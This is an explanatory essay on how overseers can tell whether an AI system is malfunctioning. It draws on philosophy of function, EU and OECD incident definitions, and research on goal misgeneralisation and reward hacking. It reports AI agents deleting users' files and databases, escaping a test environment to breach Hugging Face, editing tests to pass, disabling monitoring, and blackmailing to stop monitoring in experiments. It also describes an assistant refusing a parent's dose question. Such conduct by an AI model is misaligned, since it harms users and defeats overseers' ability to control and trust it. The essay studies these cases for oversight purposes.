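# How overseers could tell that an advanced AI system is malfunctioning

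## What overseers have to decide and what they can observe

The overseer of an AI system is the person, team, or automated program that judges whether the system works as it should. A system malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, although people disagree about what sets that standard. Overseeing an AI system is partly like finding faults in any other machine, but a mechanic who hears a strange noise can open the engine and knows from the drawings what each part is for. The most capable AI systems of 2026, which write software and operate computers for long stretches with nobody watching, have no such drawings because of how developers make them.

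### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It contains a network of simple processing units, called neurons, and each connection between two neurons has a numerical strength, called a weight. Large models have many billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes in training, so that its performance improves.

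Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet, through the model over weeks or months. A language model is trained to predict what text comes next, and in doing so it learns a broad range of facts and patterns. The developer then refines the model through further training on worked examples and through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and the training process rewards the outputs the developer wants and penalises the others. People may judge the outputs, or an automatic check may, for instance by testing whether code runs correctly.

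Developers choose a language model's training data and rewards, but nobody has spelled out how these produce its behaviour. If a bank's software miscalculates interest, a programmer can search for the faulty instruction. If a language model gives a bizarre answer, there is no such instruction to find, because no one wrote one for that answer. The ordinary code around the model has bugs too, but the model's weights determine its output. A reward shows only that an output passed a check, so two models can earn the same reward through different internal processes and behave alike until a situation arises where those processes produce different outputs.

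Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and developers train models to produce it because working in steps improves results on hard problems, especially in mathematics and coding.

A model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and set it to pursue a goal over many steps. The software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, lets it use a web browser, a memory or a computer's command line, and feeds the result of each action back to it. An agent can therefore act on a wrong guess that a chatbot would only have put into a sentence. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a case from April 2026 in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the entire live database and the backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car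 rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider.

### Three questions about a deleted folder

An overseer investigating such an event has to find out whether something is wrong with the system, what kind of failure it is, and what caused it. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others, as a series of file deletions in July 2026 shows.

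OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July. Soon afterwards, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, the investor Matt Shumer wrote that one of them had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. The software engineer Bruno Lemos at first defended the model in an internal discussion and blamed the user's settings, but a few days later he reported that it had wiped his own production database. OpenAI investigated, and Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind its coding agent Codex, explained what had happened in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. The model had tried to point HOME, the setting that holds the location of a user's personal folder, at a temporary folder, and had then deleted the personal folder by "an honest mistake". Most of the cases occurred when users had given the agent full access to the machine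 without a sandbox, a walled-off environment that limits the damage a program can do. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reported this as "almost always", but Sottiaux wrote "most commonly", so some deletions may have had another cause.

Lemos's change of mind shows that it is not obvious from a single report whether the system malfunctioned, since a user who grants sweeping permissions has also done something unwise. OpenAI conceded that such deletions should not happen, but a deleted folder is compatible with a slip in handling a setting, a general tendency to take drastic steps to get a task done, or an intention to destroy. OpenAI attributed the deletions to a slip. Yet Mediafax notes that the company's own documentation for GPT-5.6 also recorded that, in simulated tests, the model took actions that users would not expect and would find unacceptable more often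 than its predecessor did. That category includes deleting data without approval, disabling monitoring and trying to get around security mechanisms, and a mix-up over one setting does not obviously explain the last two.

The cause of a malfunction can also be explained at more than one level. In an earlier case, from December 2025, a user's log contained the command that had deleted most of the files on a Mac. Willison (2025) quotes the diagnosis that Anthropic's model Claude wrote after reading the log. According to the diagnosis, the command listed three project folders for deletion, followed by the symbol for the user's whole home folder. This fully explains what happened to the files, but it doesn't show why the model added the last item or whether it would do so again.

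The remedy depends on the kind of failure. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter, and the developer needs something stronger and more expensive. The post calls the first case a mistake, in which the system causes harm without realising it, and the second misalignment, in which the system knowingly violates the user's intent. *Model Incrimination*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also starts from the premise that behaviour alone cannot establish misalignment.

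The post supports this with ten alarming incidents that turned out to have benign explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. This looked like deception, but Anthropic's investigation found that the model had treated the planted text as a kind of attack it had been trained to ignore. The ten cases show that an innocent explanation is often available, but they are weak evidence of how often it is correct, because they were chosen to support the post's argument.

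### The evidence

An overseer can draw on several sources, none of them sufficient alone.

- Outputs and actions come first: the answer a model gave, the file an agent deleted, the message it sent.
- A transcript is the record of a whole session, with every instruction, reply and use of a tool in order. Logs record what happened on the computer meanwhile.
- Evaluations are tests that someone sets on purpose. Most measure what a model can do. An alignment evaluation has the harder job of determining whether it actually will misbehave, as UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* puts it (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute). Results in tests do not reliably predict behaviour in use.
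- The chain of thought can expose considerations that the final answer omits, though nothing guarantees that it reflects what produced the action.
- The system's account of itself is whatever it reports about its conduct, asked or unasked. In September 2026, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a coding agent under orders to leave a developer's original files alone deleted 48,218 of them, because it followed folders that were really pointers to the live files. The agent then reported the damage itself. Self-description can also track a change made in training: in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that researchers had made misaligned by further training described themselves as more harmful.
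- Internal activity means the numbers that the neurons produce while the model processes a text. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read properties from these numbers, for instance whether a statement is a lie.
- Training records include the data, the rewards and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. In Goodfire's *probe based data attribution*, researchers compared checkpoints of the openly released OLMo 2 models and found a harmful behaviour that had emerged during one stage of training. They then ranked the training examples, removed or relabelled the most suspect 30,000, and trained again from the earlier checkpoint.
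- Users and outside parties report what they see. The GPT-5.6 deletions became public this way.

Nobody can check everything an AI system does by hand, so developers run monitors. A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reads a system's output or internal activity and flags possible failures. OpenAI has one for the coding agents its own staff use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after the interaction ends, assigns a category and a severity, and alerts a team.

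### Who has access to what

The developer can in principle see everything on the list, provided it kept the records. To find out what drove an action, an investigator will try to replay the situation with one detail changed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that this requires the developer to have saved at least the transcript and a snapshot of the files from that time. Even then the replay may be inexact, because the agent may have used live internet services that have since changed.

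Outside evaluators get less access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of it. With black-box access, evaluators send the model queries and read its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of internal activity and the ability to train the model further on the evaluators' own data. White-box access gives a full view of internal activity. Most current third-party evaluations have only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). If that access includes the chain of thought, the reasoning can help evaluators distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that declines to do it or holds back.

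Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect lies by four large language models and varied how far into each model the probes could see. Most of the improvement came from moving from the text and word probabilities to a single layer of internal activity, the one nearest the output. Seeing further layers added little, and more access did not always help with kinds of lie absent from the probes' training. Access was decisive for a different task, catching a developer that passes off a response to one input as the response to another. That experiment used small classifiers, so the result may not carry over to large systems, but it suggests that an evaluator with reason to distrust the developer needs more access.

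Outside investigators can be given limited access even after a serious incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from their report.

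Regulators depend largely on what the law makes developers disclose. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach did not meet that definition. Governments also test models by arrangement with developers, as UK AISI did with a version of Claude Opus 4.5 before its release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use only internally.

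Customers see what an agent did to their own files, often before anyone else does, and they may see some of how it did the work. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, one coding agent gives users an account of its reasoning, summaries of its actions, and a way to pause or stop it at any time. Customers cannot see the model's weights or training records, or whether the same thing happened to other customers.

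### A failure nobody has seen

Even an overseer with complete access may have no confirmed cases of a malfunction on which to check a test for it. Doctors mostly avoid this problem because they, or those they learned from, have seen sick patients, and a diagnostic test can be checked on people whose illness another method has confirmed. Overseers are in roughly the same position as doctors when the malfunction is an AI system wrongly deleting files. This failure is common enough that the documentation for an earlier coding model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, treats destructive actions on data as a separate risk and describes safety training to prevent them.

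Monitors are harder to test for the failures overseers worry about most. OpenAI designed the highest severity level of its internal monitor for rare cases such as coherent scheming, in which a system works steadily against its overseers and conceals it. When SecurityBrief New Zealand described the monitor, it had run for five months over tens of millions of agent sessions. About 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation had reached the highest level. That count would be the same whether there were no such cases or the monitor missed them, and overseers have no confirmed case from a scheming system to test the monitor against.

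The Hugging Face breach shows that capable systems fail in serious ways, and overseers can learn from it. But a more capable successor may fail in a way its predecessor could not, and leave different traces. For lack of real cases, researchers use substitutes. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* stresses that many of the most worrying examples of misbehaviour come from staged experiments, in which researchers give a model a goal and access to sensitive information, then add a threat of shutdown or an opportunity to evade oversight. Other researchers deliberately plant a fault in a model and test whether a detection method finds it. These experiments all use existing models, so overseers have to extrapolate the results to a stronger model that has not yet failed in that way.

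## What counts as a malfunction

A kettle that won't boil water is broken, and nobody argues about it, because everyone agrees on what kettles are for. People agree less about what a language model is for. Its makers write down part of what they want from it and leave the rest unwritten. They train it on rewards that only approximate their wishes, and the finished model has habits that nobody chose. An overseer could judge the model by any of these, which gives four possible standards:

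- The specification is the written statement of how the system should behave. By this standard a model malfunctions when it breaks a rule in the document.
- The designers' intention is what the makers wanted, including whatever they forgot to write down or thought too obvious to mention.
- The training objective is what the training process actually rewarded: accurate prediction of text in pretraining, and a high score in reinforcement learning.
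- The statistical norm is how the system usually behaves. A malfunction is then an output that is improbable given the record of the system's normal behaviour, its baseline.

The choice among the four hardly matters when a failure is obvious. A model that answers a request for a recipe with three pages of commas fails by all of them. Many of the cases that worry overseers are less clear, and the philosophy of function helps with these because it deals with how a thing can have a function that it doesn't perform.

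### Where a function comes from

*Functions* (Godfrey-Smith, 1993) credits a 1973 article by Larry Wright with reorienting the modern debate. Wright's idea was that a thing's function explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. According to Godfrey-Smith, much of the later literature refined this idea, though several of the philosophers involved resisted that description of their work.

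A part's function can also mean its contribution to what the whole system does. Cummins took this approach in *Functional analysis* (1975), explaining how a system does something complicated by breaking the task into simpler ones and finding the part that does each. Researchers who trace a model's behaviour to particular groups of neurons work in much the same way. Such an analysis can show how a model came to delete a folder, but not whether the deletion was a malfunction, because the analysis would look the same if deleting folders were the model's job. Millikan made the general point in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) with clouds and can openers. Clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle, but they have no purpose to fail at. A can opener is still for opening cans, even if it is too broken to open any.

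On Millikan's account, a thing's history determines its function. Roughly, a thing has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that did a certain job and it exists partly because they did it. A heart has the function of pumping blood because the hearts of the animal's ancestors pumped blood and so helped the genes for hearts to spread. A thing can also get its function from whatever produced it, as a tool does from its maker's purpose. In both cases, a thing can have a function without being able to perform it, so a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood.

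Both descriptions fit a trained model, and they can conflict. Training strengthened some of the model's tendencies because they produced outputs that earned reward. This resembles selection, so it favours judging malfunction by the training objective. But a company also made the model for a purpose, which favours judging malfunction by what the designers intended. If the reward encouraged something the company didn't want, the model has one function by selection and another by design. Millikan's paper doesn't discuss such a case, and the comparison with evolution is loose because training adjusts a single network step by step, while natural selection works on populations of copies.

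On Millikan's account, if an exact duplicate of a person came together by chance, nothing in the duplicate would have a function, not even its heart, because it would have no history. Many people find this hard to accept, but Millikan accepts it. By the same reasoning, an overseer who knew all of a model's weights could not tell from them alone what the model is supposed to do, because two developers could in principle arrive at identical weights while wanting different things. The overseer would also need the training records and some evidence of what the developer wanted.

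Millikan also argues that "normal" does not just mean average. If normal conditions for mice were the average conditions mice are in, throwing every mouse but one into outer space would change what is normal for the mouse left behind. Things with a clear function may even fail most of the time, as a typical mating display perhaps does. The same problem arises if we judge an AI system against its average behavior. By that standard, a model that invents a source in nearly every answer would malfunction on the rare occasions when it cites a real one.

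### Failing at the job, and doing damage along the way

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) divides malfunctions into two kinds. A dysfunction occurs when a thing does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect from things of its type. The paper's examples are a starter motor with a few missing teeth, which sometimes fails to start the car, and a cracked windscreen wiper that leaves streaks. A misfunction occurs when a thing can do its job but also produces an unwanted side effect. For example, one model of film camera took good pictures but could overheat and burn the person holding it. An agent that completes a coding task but wipes the user's personal folder along the way has misfunctioned in this sense, even if its code is good.

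Floridi and colleagues prefer to treat "without burning anyone" as a constraint on how the camera does its job, not as part of its function. A critic could say that adding it to the function would make the distinction unnecessary, but they answer that the list of things a camera must not do would never end. Specifications for AI agents have the same problem on a larger scale, because an agent with a command line can do far more kinds of damage than a camera. A specification will therefore omit some side effects that everyone involved would call a malfunction.

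Not every unwanted side effect is a misfunction. Petrol cars pollute, for example, but we don't call them faulty for it. According to Floridi and colleagues, it depends on whether the effect is avoidable, meaning that a comparable product could do the same job without the effect and without extraordinary effort. They add that people may come to see exhaust fumes as a misfunction as cleaner cars become available at similar cost.

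Under this test, whether a language model malfunctions when it invents a fact depends partly on what other models can do. As long as every comparable model invents facts at the same rate, the inventions are a side effect, like exhaust fumes. They become a misfunction when a rival of similar ability stops inventing them. GPT-5.6 took more unacceptable actions in OpenAI's tests than its predecessor, which suggests that some of those actions were avoidable. However, the older model may have avoided them only because it was less able to carry them out.

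### The argument that a trained model cannot malfunction

Floridi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that software cannot dysfunction at all, and that it can misfunction only in a loose sense. For a trained model, a similar argument would go like this:

1. A trained model always computes what its weights determine.
2. A malfunction is a departure from what a thing is built to do.
3. What a model is built to do is compute what its weights determine.
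4. So the model itself never malfunctions, and only the hardware can.

It is easy to state the argument without the third line, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

The claim that a model always computes what its weights determine is close to true. Strictly, the weights determine a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the surrounding software usually picks one at random, so the same question can get different answers. That random choice is part of the procedure, so an unlucky draw doesn't depart from it. Copies of a model are also interchangeable, which is the core of Floridi and colleagues' argument about software. A starter motor can be worse than others of its type because its teeth have broken off. But every copy of a program contains the same instructions, so one copy can't be worse than the rest unless the machine running it is at fault.

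Copies of a model don't wear out, so when one session in ten thousand goes wrong, the overseer can look for what was different about that session. There may be many differences. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, object that the claim that software cannot malfunction treats a program as a self-contained unit. They argue that in practice many people and processes come between writing software and running it, so its performance can vary without any hardware failure or design error. An agent that relies on scaffolding, outside tools and live websites is an extreme example.

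Defining a malfunction as a departure from what a thing is built to do is harder to fault, but "built to do" is ambiguous. It can mean whatever the thing's structure makes it do, or it can mean the thing's purpose, which comes from what its makers wanted or what selection favoured.

The third line is true only on the mechanical reading. On that reading, hardware can't malfunction either, because it can't depart from mechanism. A cracked wiper does exactly what its structure makes it do, and an overheated processor follows the laws of physics as strictly as a cool one. The argument's conclusion therefore contradicts the reasoning that led to it.

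The third line is false on the other reading. A model's job is to answer questions or write code, and multiplying its weights is how it does that. A model can carry out every calculation perfectly and still fail at its job, whether we define that job by the makers' purpose, as with a can opener, or by selection, as with a heart.

Floridi and colleagues place the failure in the design. They imagine a program that someone meant to multiply two numbers but wrote by mistake so that it adds them. In their view, we should judge the running program against addition, which it does correctly, and hold the designer responsible. This is a defensible use of "malfunction", and Fresco and Primiero (2013) had already argued in *Miscomputation* that malfunction in the usual philosophical sense is only one type of computing error. But the person who needed the numbers multiplied still got the wrong answer,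 so an overseer has to find the failure whether we attribute it to the running program or to its design.

Blaming the designer also works less well for a trained model than for the adding program. De Haas and Houkes argue that even ordinary software engineers lack the complete control this argument presupposes, because no technique can reliably find every fault in software as complex as today's. The developer of a language model has even less control, because nobody wrote the model's weights.

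Floridi and colleagues do allow that a whole type of software can misfunction if a comparable type could do the same job without the side effect. This exception matters most here because overseers of AI systems mostly want to know about the model, which is the type, and only rarely about a single copy of it.

### Whether a malfunction has to do harm

Medicine has a related dispute over what makes a condition a disorder. Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, defends the view that a disorder is a harmful dysfunction. A dysfunction occurs when some mechanism in the person fails to do what it evolved to do, which is a question of fact. Whether it is harmful depends on society's values. Christopher Boorse's rival theory uses a purely factual test, under which the failure of an internal part is enough, even without harm.

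Separating the two questions is also useful for AI systems. A translation model that always gets one obscure idiom wrong has a fault that may never be worth fixing. A model that writes a convincing fraudulent letter because nobody trained it to refuse does harm, but it may be doing what its makers built it to do, which is to write good letters.

Defining malfunction to require harm would be a mistake for an overseer trying to catch problems early. If an agent tries to disable its own monitoring and a sandbox stops it, nobody is harmed, but the overseer wants to know about the attempt more than about most failures that did some damage. In the medical debate, Muckler and Taylor similarly argue that a disorder need not be harmful, and Wakefield and Conrad (2020) reply in *Harm as a necessary component of the concept of medical disorder* that it must be. For AI systems, it seems better to leave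 harm out of the definition and use it to decide which malfunctions to deal with first.

Another objection to Wakefield applies more directly to AI. According to *Mental disorder as a Roschian concept* (1995), many mental functions are neutral by-products of evolution rather than adaptations, so natural selection never designed them to do anything. Language models similarly have many abilities that developers didn't train for separately, which the models picked up while learning to predict text. When one of these abilities fails, overseers can't clearly tell from the training objective whether the model has malfunctioned.

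### Three hard cases

The four standards differ most clearly when the model does what it was taught to do or performs better than usual.

| Case | Specification | Designers' intention | Training objective | Statistical norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model earned rewards for cheating, and it cheats | Malfunction, if a rule forbids it | Malfunction | No malfunction | No malfunction, if it cheats often |
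| The model faithfully follows a flawed specification | No malfunction | Malfunction, on most readings | No malfunction, if training rewarded obedience to the document | No malfunction |
| The model gives a rare output that is correct | No malfunction | No malfunction | Depends on the stage of training | Malfunction |

For the cheating case, suppose a developer rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model discovers that it can edit the tests, an example of what researchers call reward hacking, and after release it edits a customer's tests too. The developer never wanted this, but the model is a success by the standard of its training objective. If it edits tests all the time, comparing its behavior with its statistical norm will not reveal a problem either. To say that the real objective was working code, and that the tests were only a way of measuring it,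 is to describe what the developer intended, since the training process used only the tests.

A flawed specification produces the reverse problem. A developer worried about overdoses might specify that its assistant must never state a dose of any medicine. When a parent holding a prescription with a smudged label asks how much to give a child, the assistant refuses. The refusal follows the specification exactly, but it leaves the parent guessing, so it fails the developer's intention to protect people from harm. Floridi and colleagues would check the design against the specification and then the specification against the intention. Only the second check would reveal this fault.

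The developer's intention is disputable in this case. The developer may also have wanted the assistant to follow written rules even when a rule seems wrong, because a model that overrides its rules whenever its own assessment differs is harder to oversee. On that view, the assistant worked properly, and whoever wrote the rule made the mistake.

The statistical norm does worst when a rare output is correct. If thousands of web pages credit an invention to the wrong person, a model might repeat the error almost every time but give the right name once in a thousand answers. By the statistical norm, the right name is the malfunction, yet the model's makers would be pleased with it and no sensible specification would forbid it. The pretraining objective does count against the right name, because it is a poor prediction of what web pages contain, though later training that rewards accurate answers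 would favour it. An output's rarity can be a good reason to examine it but can't make it wrong.

### What the law and official definitions assume

Article 3(49) of the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as any "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of several listed harms. The European Commission (2025) repeats this wording in its draft guidance on Article 73, which will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The guidance doesn't cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Their providers have a separate reporting duty under Article 55.

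The Act does not separately define "malfunctioning", but it defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends and sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. That suggests judging a system by what the provider both wanted and put in writing, a standard between the designers' intention and the specification. The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commission's guidance on incident reporting* fits this reading, since it describes the reporting duty as a way to hold providers accountable for "proper functionality and safety". It would be strange to say a product functions properly because it met its training objective or behaved as it usually does.

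The draft guidance is meant to follow the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, where possible. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal obligations, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

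The OECD's definition of an incident lists malfunction separately from development and use, so it allows for a system that causes harm while working properly. Identifying a malfunction therefore requires a standard other than harm. The definition doesn't give one, although the system's specification and its designers' intention would both fit. In practice, regulators can often avoid the question, because an event counts as an incident if the use of the system led to harm, whether or not anything malfunctioned.

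An agent's failed attempt to disable its monitoring would not by itself meet either definition. It could count as an "AI hazard", the OECD's separate term for potentially harmful events. An overseer who records only what the law classes as an incident will miss malfunctions like this.

### What the choice changes for an overseer

Each standard requires different evidence. An overseer can compare a transcript with a published specification without the developer's help. The statistical norm requires many past sessions, but an automated monitor can apply it without knowing what anyone wanted, so it is practical for raising an alarm. Judging by the training objective requires the developer's training records. The designers' intention is the most natural standard for the hard cases, but the evidence for it comes largely from the developer, who may have reasons to describe that intention differently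 after an accident. A specification published beforehand, even an incomplete one, gives outsiders a firmer basis for holding the developer accountable.

Until the overseer has settled on a standard, it is safer to call a behaviour aberrant, which means only that it departs from what the makers intend or from the system's own normal pattern. The term leaves open whether the model, the reward or the specification is at fault.

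The remedy depends on the cause. If the assistant that refused to state a dose was following a bad rule, the developer has to rewrite the rule, because more training on the old one would only make the refusals more consistent. If a model cheats because a faulty check rewarded cheating, the developer has to fix the check before training again, or the next version will probably learn to cheat too.

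## Breakdown and competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Very different failures can produce the same bad output. Suppose a company uses a language model to fill in expense claims, with a limit of £500 per trip. An employee hands in receipts for £620. The model submits a claim for £480 and leaves out a hotel bill of £140. At least four things could have happened:

- A fault in the machinery: the hardware or the ordinary software that runs the model garbled the answer, and the model's weights are fine.
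- A lack of ability: the model can't reliably add up that many receipts.
- Incoherence: the model can do the task, but its answers vary from run to run and this one came out wrong.
- Goal misgeneralisation: the model competently pursued a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Every correct claim in training happened to fall under the limit, and the model learned to produce claims under the limit.

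To tell these apart, the overseer can repeat the request, reword it, add an incentive for the right answer, or change the setting. The incentive might be a promise in the prompt that the company will approve an accurate claim of any size, or extra reward for accurate claims in further training. In this case the most useful test is to raise the limit to £700. If the model has learned to stay under the limit, the hotel bill will reappear. If the model can't add or a server is garbling the numbers, raising the limit won't fix the error.

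### Faults in the machinery

In August 2025 users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three separate bugs were responsible, none of them in the models' weights.

One bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to how engineers spread requests across servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used the coding tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to text that should almost never appear, so an answer in English might suddenly contain Thai or Chinese characters. The third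 bug, in the compiler that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. A workaround had hidden this bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tried changes on small groups of users first, but these checks didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. Users' reports eventually revealed the problem. The early ones looked like the usual complaints, but by late August they were so frequent and persistent that the company investigated.

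Repeating a request doesn't reliably distinguish this kind of fault from incoherence. With the compiler bug, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending partly on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. The routing bug could also look like a lack of ability, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their follow-up questions would probably go there too. The user could reword the question five times and reasonably conclude that the model couldn't answer it.

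A better clue to a breakdown is that the failure depends on which machine handles the request, whatever the task. Misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service and 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform, and it stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. An overseer who suspects a breakdown should therefore run the same request on different hardware.

This works only if the fault is in the software that runs the finished model. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a one-line error in a widely used open-source training library that corrupted weight updates while the usual measure of training error fell normally. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. Every copy of a model trained with this error inherits the damage, so changing the hardware won't help, and the damage may look like a lack of ability. Bajaj also classes 53% of 36 public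 incidents as silent, meaning no monitoring caught them. That figure is only a rough guide, since one author selected the incidents, and the sample can't include any that nobody noticed.

### A competent agent with the wrong goal

The first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation used simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only source of points. During training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

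The agent had earned reward only for reaching the coin. But in every training level, running to the right earned the same reward, and that behavior seems to have been easier to learn. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path an agent takes in a new setting. The path could come from an agent pursuing some reward, or from a "device", a fixed rule that isn't optimising anything. P(agent) is the probability of the path under the first explanation, averaged over the possible rewards and weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. P(device) is the same average over the possible devices. The goal has misgeneralised if the agent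 earns little of the intended reward and P(agent) is greater than P(device) on average over its paths. The researchers calculated both probabilities in a small grid world. Nobody can list all the goals a language model might have, so overseers can't apply the definition directly, but they can use it as a guide and look for skilled behaviour that serves an unintended goal.

Identifying an agent's goal takes work even in a game. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, and researchers needed further experiments to show that "move right" described its goal better. Sometimes the training doesn't specify the right goal. In one maze, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem, but its training hadn't indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

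Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They also produced both kinds of failure in one agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully and kept doing so as its own score fell, even though the score was available to it throughout.

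Their example with a language model is less dramatic. They showed the model Gopher ten worked dialogues about sums with two unknown quantities, in which it had to get the missing values from the user. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied, "What's 6?" It had learned to produce at least one question before answering.

For a failure to count as goal misgeneralisation, the model must have been able to do what its designers wanted. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of further training, makes it perform well. They call this definition provisional, but it is useful in practice. If one line of instruction stops Gopher from outputting requests for the value of 6, the model could already do the arithmetic. A model that lacks an ability will keep failing when the overseer repeats or rewords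 the request, and no incentive will make much difference.

### When the reward itself is wrong

The CoinRun agent went wrong even though its reward was correct. In reward hacking, the reward or test has a loophole, and the model exploits it to earn a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. For example, in *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before any test ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. Its instructions included hints about these tricks. In the runs where it learned them, it was cheating nearly every time by the end of training.

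A reward-hacking model can be just as competent and consistent as the CoinRun agent, so the four tests don't distinguish them. Overseers can tell them apart by checking the training records to see whether cheating earned reward. If only the intended behaviour earned reward, and the trouble began in new settings, the developer needs more varied training. Reward hacking is one possible explanation of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026.

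### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model can learn something much broader than the behaviour it is trained on. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, praising dictators or recommending crimes. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

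*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions that they had registered in advance. As a control, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. This suggested that the misbehaviour depended on the intent the examples implied. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later weakened this evidence in *Conditional misalignment*, where they found that a model trained on the security-course version also gives misaligned answers if the question mentions an educational purpose.

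Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and personal finance can have the same effect as training on insecure code. One model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer. Because a score was enough, they suspect that the broad tendency was already present in some form.

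Reward hacking can have the same effect. As Jose and Stastny's model learned to cheat, it misbehaved more in unrelated scenarios, including one where it could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague. Misbehaviour did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Adding a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this case mostly prevented the spread. Teaching the model the same idea beforehand with about 56,000 artificial documents did not prevent it. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, and then ended up more misaligned than models without that preparation. However, Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after reward hacking on real coding tasks, although deception and sabotage of oversight increased.

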